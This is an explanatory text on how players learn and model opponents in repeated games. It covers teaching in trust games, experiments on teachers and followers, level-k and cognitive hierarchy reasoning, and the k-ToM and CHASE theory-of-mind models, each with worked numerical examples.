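Camerer and colleagues tested this version on a trust game, in which one borrower meets eight lenders in turn, one per round. Each lender decides whether to lend, and the borrower then repays or defaults:

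| | Lender earns | Borrower earns |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 |

A few borrowers are "honest", meaning the experimenter gives them payoffs that make default worthless. The lenders don't know which kind they face, but they can see how the borrower treated earlier lenders. If a lender expects honest borrowers to repay and all others to default, lending has a higher expected payoff than not lending when 40h − 100 · (1 − h) > 10, where h is the chance that the borrower is honest, so h must be above 0.79.

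Suppose that lenders keep lending to an ordinary borrower as long as she repays and stop for good when she defaults. If she defaults at once, she earns 150 and then 10 in each of the remaining seven rounds, or 220 in all. If she repays seven times and defaults on the last loan, she earns 7 · 60 + 150 = 570. Each time she postpones the default, she gives up 90 in the current round and gains 140 in the next, so postponing is worthwhile whenever ε is above 0.64. She defaults in the eighth round because no round follows it.

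Standard game theory has trouble explaining why anyone would lend when one borrower faces eight lenders in turn. If everyone knows that the borrower is ordinary, the eighth lender expects a default and refuses. The seventh lender then sees that she has nothing to gain by repaying him, so he refuses too, and so on back to the first. The usual solution is to assume that some borrowers may be honest. An ordinary borrower can then build a reputation by imitating them for a while, and lenders update the probability that she is honest by Bayes' rule after each repayment. The last lender lends only if that probability is at least 0.79. The seventh needs only 0.79², or 0.62, because even an ordinary borrower may repay him to protect her reputation. With n rounds left, including the current one, the threshold is 0.79 to the power n. If a third of borrowers are honest, an ordinary borrower always repays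 in the first three rounds and sometimes defaults from the fourth.

The teaching model produces a similar pattern with lenders who never think about honesty. If lending and not lending both start with an attraction of 10, and φ = 0.5, δ = 1, g = 0 and N(0) = 1, one repayment lifts the attraction of lending to 30 and a second lifts it to 36. A default after that would drop it to −37. Only the borrower needs foresight. The lenders carry what they have learned from one borrower to the next, whereas in the reputation equilibrium every new borrower starts with a clean record.

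In Camerer and colleagues' data, the teaching model predicted play better than a reputation model with types, to which they had added softmax noise to make the comparison fair. *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information* (Chong, Camerer and Ho, 2005) extended the comparison to 28 sessions of trust games and entry games. In an entry game, an established firm faces a series of possible competitors and can fight the early ones at a loss to deter the rest. The paper's teaching model used a version of EWA with one free parameter and allowed for long-run players who don't look ahead. It again fitted much better than the standard equilibrium models. The paper's estimates suggested that most of the long-run players were sophisticated and that the short-run players became more so with experience.

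The teaching model's advantage is only indirect evidence of teaching, because the two models make different assumptions about both lenders and borrowers. The advantage could come from assuming that lenders learn by habit instead of by Bayes' rule, whatever the borrowers are doing. The estimate that most long-run players look ahead is more direct evidence, since the model could have classed them as myopic. But a borrower who repays because she thinks it wrong to default also looks like a teacher until the last round.

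### Teachers and followers

One way to separate teaching from habit or decency is to ask players what they expect, then look for moves that, given those expectations, make sense only as an investment. *Convergence* (Hyndman, Ozbay and colleagues, 2012) did this with 64 students in New York. They played two games for 20 rounds each, with three options per player, and changed partners only between games. Before every move, they stated how likely their partner was to choose each option, and they earned more for accuracy.

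Each game had one equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and no other outcome was better for both players, so it was fairly obvious what anyone would want to teach. A player can solve one of the games by elimination, repeatedly striking out any option that is worse than another no matter what the partner does, but this method doesn't solve the other game. Hyndman and colleagues count a player as a teacher if she keeps playing her part of the equilibrium even though her stated beliefs favour a different option.

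In one pair in the second game, the column player taught by choosing his equilibrium option for five rounds, while his partner ignored it. He gave up in round 6, the same round in which she first tried hers. After seeing her choice, he went back to teaching, and both played the equilibrium from round 9 to the end. In another pair, the row player taught for ten rounds and then stopped because her partner's beliefs never moved far enough. Her partner had happened to choose the right option three times, and he would have earned 37 per cent more if he had stayed with it after the first.

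About half the pairs settled on the equilibrium, 17 of 32 in the first game and 16 of 32 in the second. In these pairs, the player who settled first usually did so three or four rounds before her beliefs justified it, while the other player's moves and beliefs changed together. Hyndman and colleagues concede that their method produces some of this gap, because they identified the first player by when her moves settled. The pairs that never settled provide evidence without this problem. In those pairs, players chose the equilibrium option four or more times in a row on 12 occasions, and only 3 of these runs began as best responses to the player's beliefs. Of the 50 such runs on other options, 36 began as best responses.

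The failed pairs lacked a quick learner. Hyndman and colleagues fitted weighted fictitious play to each player's stated beliefs. The decay parameter φ (γ in their notation), which measures memory, averaged 0.85 in the failed pairs. Among followers in the successful pairs, it averaged 0.56 in one game and 0.62 in the other. Suppose a partner plays something else for three rounds and then the equilibrium option for three. A player with φ = 0.56 expects that option with probability 0.85, and a player with φ = 0.85 expects it with probability 0.62. Failed attempts to teach lasted 5.6 rounds on average, whereas a follower in a successful pair typically joined in after about three.

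### Partners and strangers

Teaching is an investment in one particular partner, so it should fade when partners change. It should also fade when players can't see each other's payoffs, because then nobody knows what to teach. Hyndman and colleagues ran both variations. The share of moves that matched the equilibrium, in per cent, was:

| | Game solvable by elimination, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Other game, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
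|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner, all payoffs visible | 56.7 | 64.5 | 45.8 | 55.3 |
| Same partner, own payoffs only | 29.2 | 32.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| New partner every round | 28.5 | 36.0 | 14.5 | 7.0 |

Hiding the partner's payoffs would make no difference to an adaptive learner, so the second row is strong evidence that people use those payoffs. It is weaker evidence of teaching, because a player might use her partner's payoffs only to guess his next move. The third row is weaker evidence than it looks, because two adaptive learners who happen to meet at the equilibrium can keep each other there if they stay together, but not if the experimenter separates them after every round.

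One detail counts against the teaching account. Hyndman and colleagues write that players who went against their beliefs chose the equilibrium option less often in the variations than in the main experiment in all cases, but their own table shows an exception. In the game solvable by elimination, these players chose it 67.7 per cent of the time over the first ten rounds with new partners and 61.8 per cent with the same partner. Many players in that game therefore made the "teacher's" move when there was hardly anyone to teach. They may have solved the game and trusted the solution more than the beliefs they had written down. When the experiment continued to 60 rounds, these players reached the equilibrium in 93 per cent of their final moves, apparently by dropping bad options one after another. In the game that elimination can't solve, the figures fit the teaching account, with 33.3 per cent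 for new partners and 46.3 per cent for the same partner, and equilibrium play with new partners never took off.

Asking players to state their beliefs may itself encourage them to teach, which would fit Rutström and Wilcox's finding that asking changes early play. When 40 other students played without stating beliefs, 65 per cent of pairs settled in the first game but only 25 per cent in the second, half the rate in the main experiment. With so few pairs, that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

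### Teachers who want different things

Most interactions have no single lesson that suits both sides. Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Dumbing down rational players*, used a game in which the players disagree about where to end up. In each cell, type 1's payoff comes first:

| | Type 2 plays X | Type 2 plays Y | Type 2 plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 plays X | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| Type 1 plays Y | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
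| Type 1 plays Z | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

Y is the assertive choice. If one player insists on it, the other's best response is to give way and play Z, which gives the insistent player her favourite equilibrium. If both play Y, both get their worst payoff. Both playing X is a compromise equilibrium. Type 2 has more reason to insist on Y, because her favourite equilibrium pays her 8 more than the compromise, while type 1's pays him only 4 more. Students in Paris played the game for 30 rounds and stated their beliefs before each round. Forty of them kept the same partner throughout, and 36 had a new partner every round.

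With a fixed partner, a player who had just chosen an option raised her stated probability that her partner would play the best response to it by 6 to 11 percentage points more than his past moves warranted. With new partners, who had not seen the move, the shift was at most 1 point and could have been chance. The shift with fixed partners is essentially the correction weighted by κ in influence learning, seen here in reported beliefs instead of in a small difference in fit.

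Using this influence on purpose was less common. Type 2 players chose Y against their own stated beliefs in 6.6 of the 30 rounds with a fixed partner and in 4.0 with strangers. Type 1 players did so in 4.7 and 5.0 rounds, so a fixed partner made little difference to them. Random mistakes probably don't explain the type 2 choices, because playing Y when Z is best loses more than any other error in the game, and people should make errors less often when they lose more by them.

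Terracol and Vaksmann analysed 17 of the 20 fixed pairs, excluding three in which a player reported absurd or unchanging beliefs. Six pairs ended at type 1's favourite outcome, six at type 2's and two at the compromise, while three did not settle on any outcome. Type 2 played Y against her beliefs in 26 per cent of rounds in the pairs that ended at her favourite outcome, compared with 12 per cent in those that ended at type 1's. With six pairs in each group, this difference only just approaches significance.

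Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication*, varied the incentives directly. They used four games in which a pair can coordinate on X or on Y, and X is better for both. A player should choose X only if she expects her partner to do so at least 80 per cent of the time, in all four. What differs is how much the row player gains when the pair moves from Y to X, and how much she loses in each round that she plays X alone. Hyndman and colleagues later computed how many pairs settled on each option within 20 rounds:

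| Row player's gain from moving to X | Her loss per round of playing X alone | Pairs settling on X | Pairs settling on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 4 | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| 28 | 12 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 8 | 12 | 26.7% | 40.0% |

The cleanest comparison is between table rows with the same loss. The larger gain comes from adding the same amount to the row player's payoffs from X and Y whenever her partner plays X. This leaves the payoff difference between X and Y unchanged, so a fictitious player with given beliefs would choose identically in the two games, but a teacher would choose differently because moving play to X is worth more to her. The difference is about 11 percentage points at either level of loss, in the direction that teaching predicts. However, it is modest, and a reinforcement learner could also respond to the higher payoffs.

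### When nobody teaches

Experimenters have not found teaching in some games where it would be profitable. Terracol and Vaksmann describe a public-goods experiment in which players' beliefs did not account for how their own contributions might affect the others, though the game's complicated rules could have discouraged teaching. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and a firm might overproduce to teach its rivals to cut back. Players copied one another instead, so rivals would respond to overproduction by producing more themselves.

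In a Cournot experiment, people played against computer programs that followed standard learning rules. They often worked out that the program was learning and taught it, for their own profit, unless it learned by imitation. Yet in earlier data on people playing the same kind of game against each other, behaviour looked adaptive and nobody seemed to teach. People evidently can teach a learner, so they may not teach each other because it is hard to find out how another person learns. Unlike a program that keeps to its rule, a human opponent may learn slowly or may be trying to teach too.

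In sophisticated EWA, sophisticated players don't have to find out how adaptive players learn, because they know the learning rule and its parameters from the start. Hyndman and colleagues think real teachers begin by assuming their opponent learns fast, watch how he responds, and give up if he turns out to be slow. Their experiment fits this account, but they don't model it formally. A formal model would need a player who forms beliefs about how her opponent learns and revises them as she plays.

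## How can "I think that you think" be computed?

To predict where the hider will go, the seeker must predict where he expects her to look. His expectation depends in turn on what he thinks she expects of him, and this chain has no natural end. Sophisticated EWA avoids the regress by solving for choice probabilities that are consistent with one another, as if the players had finished reasoning before the game began. A player who has to learn how her opponent thinks during the game needs to stop the chain at some finite depth and be able to revise that depth as she plays.

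### Stopping after a few steps

The level-k model is the simplest way to end the regress of "I think that you think". A level-0 player follows some rule that ignores other people's thinking, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In a large beauty contest, players name numbers from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level 0 might choose at random and average 50, so level 1 names 33 and level 2 names 22.

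In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, players instead expect the others to be a mixture of all the levels below their own. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, quote estimates from that work of about 20 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and fewer at higher levels. This is close to a Poisson distribution with an average level of 1.5. A level-2 player assumes that no one else is at her own level or higher, so she takes the others to be 40 per cent level 0 and 60 per cent level 1. She expects an average of 40, so she names 27.

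Both models work for a single round. Suppose everyone expects a level-0 hider to favour the left. Then a level-1 seeker looks left, a level-2 hider goes right, a level-3 seeker looks right and a level-4 hider goes left again. But over sixty rounds, a level-3 seeker would look right every time, and a hider who only counted her moves would beat her after the first few.

In repeated games, level 0 therefore also has to respond to what has happened so far, so that the levels above have something new to respond to, and players have to revise their estimates of the opponent's level. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that researchers had studied most of these models only in one-shot games. Similarly, *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises GR2, an earlier method for artificial agents, for using a Poisson hierarchy that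 stays fixed during play.

### Judging a partner's depth in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The stag is worth more, so a hunter should pursue it if she expects her partner to do the same. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) had the hunters take turns moving through a maze, so each step gave some evidence of which animal a hunter was pursuing.

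A hunter in the model assigns a value to every combination of her own and her partner's positions. The value is the payoff at those positions plus the payoffs she expects from all later moves. She tends to step towards higher values, following a softmax rule. But the payoffs she can expect depend on how her partner moves, and he moves by his own values, which depend on how she moves.

Yoshida and colleagues avoid this circularity by computing the values in layers. At depth 1, each hunter computes values as if the partner moved at random. At depth 2, she assumes that he uses depth-1 values, and at depth 3 that he uses depth-2 values. Because the numbering starts at one, a depth-1 hunter has zero-order theory of mind and a depth-2 hunter has first-order.

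In a simulation on a track of 16 positions, depth-1 hunters valued the stag only when the partner already stood in the right place. Pairs of shallow hunters ended up at the rabbit, while pairs of deep hunters converged on the stag.

The best depth is one more than the partner's, so a hunter has to work out his depth d from his steps. If all depths are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

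P(d | steps) ∝ P(step 1 | d) · P(step 2 | d) · … · P(step n | d)

The player picks the most probable value of d, her opponent's depth of reasoning, and plays at depth d + 1. She limits the depths she considers possible for him, which stops two such players from reasoning ever deeper in response to each other. In a simulated game between players with limits of 4 and 3, the first player had identified the second's limit after about 20 moves and was playing one step above it.

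Yoshida and colleagues then asked six people to hunt with a computer partner on a two-dimensional grid, with one moving stag and two stationary rabbits. Whoever caught a rabbit earned 10 points, and if the hunters caught the stag, each earned 20. Hunters lost a point for every move. One version of the partner went for a rabbit unless both hunters were already close to the stag, while the other chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearer. Each person played forty rounds, in blocks that alternated between the two versions.

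The researchers pooled the choices and compared sixteen models. In eight, the person always played at the same depth, from 1 to 8. In the other eight, the person inferred the partner's depth after every move, with a ceiling from 1 to 8. The models with inference explained the choices better, and the most probable ceiling was 5. Studies that fit the cognitive hierarchy to one-shot games usually find an average of only one and a half to two steps.

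The figure of 5 deserves caution. The deeper partner played at depth 5, so nobody had a reason to go beyond depth 6. In the simpler track game, the values were almost identical from depth 4 upwards. The pooled data also can't show how much the six people differed.

The evidence that people adapted to their partner is stronger, but it is not quite evidence of theory of mind. None of the sixteen models describes a player who attributes no goals to the partner and simply adjusts to how often he goes for the stag. Yoshida and colleagues did consider another kind of player without theory of mind, one who takes pleasure in the partner's payoffs, and they show that two such players can settle into exactly the same behaviour as two deep reasoners. But such a player would treat both computer partners alike, whereas the people in the experiment changed their approach from one to the other.

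In a 2010 follow-up, the same group recorded brain activity while people played the stag hunt with a computer partner whose depth of reasoning varied. Activity in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the player's uncertainty about the partner's strategy, and activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer surface of the frontal lobes, tracked the player's own depth of reasoning. The first result may fit the extra caution of Hsieh and colleagues' patients with medial prefrontal damage, but the link is speculative because the stag hunt and the inspection game are very different tasks.

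A hunter in this model assumes that her partner's depth is fixed. She doesn't consider that he may also be drawing conclusions about her. Yoshida and colleagues accept that a model of deception would have to include this possibility.

### What 0-ToM tracks

The k-ToM model represents "I think that you think" with a family of players, in which a player of order k tries to learn how a less sophisticated opponent learns. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) define these players in *The Social Bayesian Brain*. They have used the players as computer opponents for people, and later for other primates, and have also fitted them as models to the choices of those who faced them.

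The family starts with 0-ToM, who treats the opponent as a biased coin whose bias may drift. A 0-ToM hider keeps an estimate x of the log-odds that the seeker will look left, and a variance S that measures how unsure he is of it. In this form q = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the corresponding probability, and L is 1 if she looked left and 0 if she looked right. After each round he computes

S ← 1 / [1 / (S + σ) + q · (1 − q)]

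x ← x + S · (L − q)

Like the learning rules for reinforcement and fictitious play, the second line multiplies a surprise by a learning rate. Here the learning rate is the hider's own uncertainty, which the first line updates. The volatility σ adds to this uncertainty in every round, because the seeker's habits may have changed. The term q · (1 − q) reduces it, most strongly when q is near one half, because an observation is most informative about the log-odds when the outcome was hard to predict. With σ close to zero, the estimate settles on the frequency of the seeker's past choices, and 0-ToM becomes a fictitious player.

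When he forecasts her next move, he also pulls the probability towards one half to allow for his uncertainty. The course chapter *Reading Other Minds* gives the formula as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / √(1 + 0.36 · S)))

He then chooses by softmax like any other player.

### Seven lefts in ten rounds

Suppose a seeker has looked left, left, right, left, left, right, left, left, right and left. A 0-ToM hider starts with x = 0 and S = 1, and his volatility is σ = 0.1. In the first round, q is 0.5, S falls to 0.86, and x rises to 0.86 · 0.5 = 0.43. In the third round she unexpectedly looks right, and x falls from 0.74 to 0.24. After ten rounds x is 0.64 and S is 0.63, so he expects her to look left with probability 0.64. Hiding on the left would earn him 0.36 on average and hiding on the right 0.64. With λ = 5, he hides on the left with probability 0.20.

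A 1-ToM seeker assumes that she faces a hider like this one. She applies his equations to her own ten choices and gets the same 0.20. Looking left is therefore worth 0.20 to her and looking right is worth 0.80, so she looks right with probability 0.95. The first-order seeker in the opening example reasoned the same way.

The order of her choices matters as well as the total. If she had looked left seven times and then right three times, the hider's forecast would be 0.51 and he would hide on the left with probability 0.47, leaving her almost nothing to exploit. A fictitious player would forecast 0.70 in both cases because he weighs all ten rounds equally.

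An influence learner infers her opponent's beliefs from his moves, which can mislead her. A 1-ToM player avoids this mistake by inferring his beliefs from her own moves, since those are what he has been watching.

### Learning how he learns

The seeker in this example knew the hider's volatility and λ. A 1-ToM player has to estimate both, because a hider with a long memory and one with a short memory would form different beliefs from the same ten choices.

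After the sequence of seven lefts and three rights, she can use his next choice to tell the two hiders apart. A hider who weighs all ten rounds equally will hide on the left with probability 0.12, and one with σ = 0.1 will do so with probability 0.47. If he now hides on the left, she has evidence that his memory is short, because the hider with the shorter memory is about four times as likely to make that choice. The two probabilities would have differed much less after the other sequence.

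Instead of comparing two candidates, 1-ToM adjusts a continuous estimate. For a single hidden parameter θ, such as his volatility on a log scale, with T as her uncertainty about it, her update is

T ← 1 / [1 / (T + τ) + p · (1 − p) · W²]

θ ← θ + T · W · (H − p)

Here H is 1 if he hid on the left and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability she had given to his hiding there, so H − p is her surprise at his move. W measures how much her forecast, in log-odds, would have changed if θ had been slightly higher. She raises her estimate of θ if a higher value would have made his actual move look more likely. If it would have made no difference, W is zero and she learns nothing about θ from this round. τ allows his parameters to drift, as σ allows her habits to drift in his model of her. With two or more hidden parameters, T becomes a matrix and the update works the same way.

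Devaine and colleagues call such a player meta-Bayesian, meaning a Bayesian observer of another Bayesian observer. Her opponent's moves affect her forecast only through what she learns from them about his parameters. *Reading Other Minds* includes a simplified 1-ToM player who takes these parameters as known, so her forecast depends only on her own past moves.

*Reading Other Minds* reports a test of how well such parameters can be estimated, using 20 simulated 0-ToM players who each made 120 choices. The fitting procedure recovered how consistently the players chose the better option, but it gave only rough estimates of their volatility. A 1-ToM player faces much the same estimation problem during the game, but even a tenfold error about her opponent's volatility usually changes her forecasts only slightly.

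The same insensitivity also limits what researchers can infer from players' choices. In a second test, with simulated 1-ToM players and 150 choices each, the procedure recovered how strictly the players themselves chose, but little about what they believed their opponent's parameters to be. Even when 1-ToM fits someone's choices well, researchers therefore learn little about which kind of learner she takes her opponent to be.

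### Opponents of unknown order

From the second order up, a player also has to work out her opponent's order. 2-ToM allows for a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM opponent, 3-ToM for these two or a 2-ToM opponent, and so on. For each order j that she considers possible, she runs a separate simulation of the opponent, with its own hidden parameters, and gets a separate forecast p(j) that he will choose left. She also holds a probability c(j) that he is of order j. Her overall forecast is the average of the separate ones, weighted by these probabilities:

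p = sum over j of c(j) · p(j)

When he does choose left, she applies Bayes' rule:

c(j) ← c(j) · p(j) / [sum over i of c(i) · p(i)]

When he chooses right, 1 − p(j) replaces p(j) throughout. An order becomes more probable if its simulation predicted his move better than the others did.

Now suppose the hider is a 2-ToM player and the seeker is the one who looked left in seven of ten rounds. If she is 1-ToM, he expects her to look left with probability 0.05, as calculated above. Suppose that if she is 0-ToM, his own record would lead her to look left with probability 0.80. He considers the two orders equally likely, so he forecasts that she will look left with probability 0.425. She looks right, which raises his probability that she is 1-ToM from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) = 0.83. Had she looked left, it would have fallen to 0.06.

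He also updates the hidden parameters within each simulation, but he now multiplies each correction by c(j), so her moves barely change the parameters for an order that he has nearly ruled out. This is sensible, since he can learn little about the memory of an imaginary 0-ToM player from moves that a 1-ToM player made.

All orders have the same number of free parameters, because a researcher fits only the player's own volatility and noise, and sometimes a bias towards one option. The player estimates the opponent's parameters, so the researcher doesn't fit them. A penalty per parameter, like the one Hsieh and colleagues used to compare learning rules, would therefore not penalise the higher orders for their far more elaborate calculations.

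To compare how the orders behave, Devaine and colleagues simulated them against a random opponent in hide-and-seek and regressed each player's choices on both players' past choices. 0-ToM seekers tend to copy the opponent's recent moves. 1-ToM players tend to alternate their own, since they expect the opponent to have noticed them. 2-ToM players alternate their own moves and also avoid the opponent's last choice. The regression predicted 86 per cent of choices at the lowest order but 72 per cent at the highest, 3-ToM. This is because the higher orders change their behaviour as their beliefs about the opponent change, which a simple regression can't capture.

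The order in k-ToM therefore describes how a player learns, whereas the level in a cognitive hierarchy describes how many steps she takes to reach a choice. Two 1-ToM players with different experience of their opponents may choose differently in the same situation.

### Who is at the bottom?

Every order rests on the assumed behaviour of order zero. Suppose the seeker has again looked left seven times and then right three times. Three plausible level-0 hiders, all with λ = 5 where it applies, give her three different answers:

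| Level-0 hider | Probability that he hides on the left | Her best response |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all ten rounds equally | 0.12 | Look right |
| 0-ToM with σ = 0.1 | 0.47 | Look right, but it hardly matters |
| Stays after a win, shifts after a loss | 1 | Look left |

The last hider goes left because he stays put after a win, when she looked on the other side, and switches after a loss, when she looked on his. Either way, he next hides on the side where she did not just look.

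Devaine and colleagues concede that their choice of level 0 is somewhat arbitrary, as it is in the cognitive hierarchy. They defend 0-ToM by arguing against the alternatives. A level-0 player who ignored feedback would do badly in many kinds of interaction. One who played the mixed equilibrium would leave higher-order players nothing to predict, making theory of mind useless. A level-0 player could also be a reinforcement learner, but in hide-and-seek the value of each option carries the same information as the opponent's probability of choosing it. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations of competitive games, higher-order players tended to classify reinforcement learners as 0-ToM.

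The hidden parameters let the model predict some other kinds of opponent. A 1-ToM seeker could come to treat the hider in the last row as a 0-ToM player with a very short memory, and would then predict him well. This would not work against a hider who alternated between left and right, because 0-ToM responds to the seeker's moves and no setting of its parameters makes it alternate regardless of them.

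Other models change the lowest level of reasoning. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) adds a level below order zero, where agents treat other people's actions as part of the environment, and its order-zero agents model opponents of that kind. Manenti, Khoneiveh and Gläscher (2025), in *A new multi-level Theory of Mind model for strategic decision-making scenarios*, replace the single level-0 strategy with a changing belief over several strategies. Their model correctly identified the strategies behind simulated games of matching pennies, which has the same structure as hide-and-seek, but simulations can't show whether it describes people better.

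### Always one step ahead

A k-ToM player assumes that her opponent has a lower order than she does, so when two players of the same order meet, both are wrong. In simulated hide-and-seek between two 2-ToM, two 3-ToM or two 4-ToM players, each player almost always came to believe that the other was exactly one order below, and their forecasts were no better than chance.

In the battle of the sexes, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which, underestimating the other player does less harm. When two 2-ToM players meet, the first comes to believe the second is 0-ToM, while the second comes to believe the first is 1-ToM. The first then behaves like a 1-ToM player, as the second expects, and the two coordinate well.

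Devaine and colleagues suggest that a k-ToM player may instead be capable of reasoning to any depth but believe from the start that nobody else reasons beyond depth k − 1. A modeller could relax that belief. Yoshida and colleagues' ceiling on the partner's depth works similarly.

The beauty contests that Camerer and colleagues analysed offer some support for the assumption, but only among new players. Experienced sophisticated players considered that others might be as sophisticated as they were, which a k-ToM player can't do.

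### The cost of another order

Each order simulates all the orders below it, and those simulations contain their own simulations. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) counts the numbers that a player must carry from one round to the next in tomsup, an open Python implementation of k-ToM. The count is 2 for 0-ToM, 13 for 1-ToM and 37 for 2-ToM. Even with two players and two options, a person who reasoned exactly this way at the second order would have to track far more numbers than anyone can hold in mind. VBA, the toolbox from the creators of k-ToM, handles only games with two players and two options.

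The size of these numbers makes k-ToM less plausible as a literal description of conscious thought, but not necessarily as a description of behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that players in their own model compute the optimal strategy or know that they are making inferences. They suggest that evolution or low-level learning may have tuned people to act as if they did.

Some versions of the recursion need less computation. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) sets the number of levels according to the player's computing resources. Its level-2 player learns one table of values for her own options and another for her opponent's, which is possible because both players see all past choices and rewards. Sohail and colleagues describe the ToMk model, whose level-0 player responds, with some noise, to the opponent's recent choice frequencies.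 Higher levels simulate the levels below from the opponent's side, and the player continually updates her confidence in each. ToMk updates this confidence by a rule of thumb, whereas the related CHASE model uses Bayes' rule to update a belief about the opponent's level.

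## How does a player judge how deeply an opponent reasons?

In hide-and-seek, a seeker learns little about how deeply the hider reasons, because there are only two hiding places and several depths lead to the same one. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, which makes the depths easier to tell apart. Buergi and colleagues built the CHASE model (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment) around this game in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*. Their players pick numbers on a circle, and whoever lands exactly one step ahead of the other wins. In the standard version, the winner gains 1 point, the loser loses 1, and a tie earns nothing. In equilibrium everyone picks at random, but people are bad at producing random sequences, so an opponent usually has habits, and CHASE starts from those.

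### Levels built on habits

A level-0 player in CHASE ignores his opponent and tends to repeat whatever he has been playing lately. Each move a has an attraction A(a), which he updates after every round:

A(a) ← A(a) + α · [I(a) − A(a)]

I(a) is 1 for the move he just played and 0 for the others, and α sets how quickly older moves fade. The word "attraction" comes from EWA, but no payoff enters this formula. It is a record of how often he has made each move, with recent rounds counting most. Softmax turns the record into probabilities:

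P(a | 0) = exp(λ · A(a)) / sum over m of exp(λ · A(m))

(Buergi and colleagues write β for the softmax parameter λ, and use λ for the extra or reduced weight that a player gives to losses.)

A player at level k expects the other to be at level k − 1 and values each move accordingly:

V(a | k) = sum over m of π(a, m) · P(m | k−1)

Here π(a, m) is her payoff from a when he plays m, and softmax again gives her choice probabilities, P(a | k). A level-1 player responds to the opponent's recent moves, which is fictitious play with a fading memory. A level-2 player expects him to respond to her recent moves, so she starts from the record of her own play. Higher levels continue to alternate, with odd levels starting from the opponent's past moves and even levels from the player's own.

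Someone who always reasoned at one level would be easy to beat, so CHASE lets players move between levels, up to a personal maximum K. A player with K = 3 thinks that her opponent may be at level 0, 1 or 2. She holds a probability B(k) for each level and starts each match with equal probabilities. When he plays move m, the evidence for level k is L(k) = P(m | k), the probability that level k had given to that move. Bayes' rule then gives

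B(k) ← L(k) · B(k) / [sum over j of L(j) · B(j)]

Her forecast of his next move averages the levels' predictions, and she values her own moves against that average:

p(m) = sum over k of B(k) · P(m | k)

V(a) = sum over m of π(a, m) · p(m)

A CHASE player weighs her options against all the levels of reasoning she considers possible for her opponent, and softmax turns the resulting values into her choice. The hunters in Yoshida and colleagues' model instead settle on the opponent's most probable depth and reason one step deeper.

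A player tracks far fewer numbers in CHASE than in k-ToM. With K = 3, a CHASE player carries nine numbers from round to round (two sets of three attractions, plus three beliefs), while a 2-ToM player needs 37 in a game with only two options. CHASE needs fewer because it assumes more about the opponent. The player simulates her opponent with her own α and λ, so she assumes his memory and noise are like hers instead of estimating them. She also assumes that his level stays fixed, and never considers that he may be judging hers.

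### Two rounds of scissors

Suppose a player and her opponent have both mostly been playing rock. A level-0 opponent will play rock again, and a level-1 opponent will play paper to beat her rock. A level-2 opponent expects her to play paper against his rock, so he will play scissors. Suppose also that each level makes its predicted move with probability 0.8 and each of the other two moves with probability 0.1, and that she initially assigns probability one third to each level.

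At first all three moves look equally likely to her, so she has no reason to prefer any move. After he plays scissors, her belief in level 2 rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8, and her beliefs in the other two levels fall to 0.1 each. She now expects scissors with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.66, and rock and paper with probability 0.17 each. Her expected payoff is 0.66 − 0.17 = 0.49 for rock, 0 for scissors and −0.49 for paper. With λ = 5 she plays rock with probability 0.91. If he plays scissors again and the levels' predictions haven't changed, her belief in level 2 becomes 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.97.

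The predictions change in the third round. If his attractions began at 0.8 for rock and 0.1 for each of the others, with α = 0.3, two rounds of scissors have raised scissors to 0.56 and lowered rock to 0.39. A level-2 opponent will expect her to play rock against his scissors, so he will switch to paper. A fictitious player would expect more scissors, play rock and lose, while the CHASE player expects paper and plays scissors.

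If he does play paper, though, she learns nothing about whether he is at level 1 or level 2, because her favourite is still rock and a level-1 opponent would play paper too. She can tell two levels apart only in rounds where they predict different moves.

The figure of 0.8 is also too high for the deeper levels. With λ = 2 and the same starting attractions for both players, levels 0 and 1 make their favoured moves with probability 0.67 and level 2 with probability 0.58, because each step of reasoning adds noise. A level-2 opponent is therefore harder to recognise, even for a player who follows the rule perfectly.

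### How much should one move count?

People differ in how quickly they change their minds about an opponent. CHASE captures this with a parameter γ, which reshapes the evidence before it enters Bayes' rule. In place of L(k), the player uses

exp(γ · L(k)) / [sum over j of exp(γ · L(j))]

At γ = 0, every level receives the same support whatever the opponent does, so the player never learns. In the example, a player with γ = 3 believes in level 2 with probability 0.80 after the first scissors, almost exactly the probability Bayes' rule alone gives. With γ = 1, she reaches only 0.50 and needs three matching moves to reach 0.80. Values above 3 would make her too confident too soon.

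Bayes' rule compares ratios of probabilities, so a move with zero probability under some level would eliminate that level for good. After the transformation, only differences between probabilities matter, so no single move can change the odds between two levels by more than a factor of exp(γ). This limit makes sense against human opponents, who sometimes press the wrong key.

Buergi and colleagues measure how far a belief has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions:

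update = sum over k of B_new(k) · ln[B_new(k) / B_old(k)]

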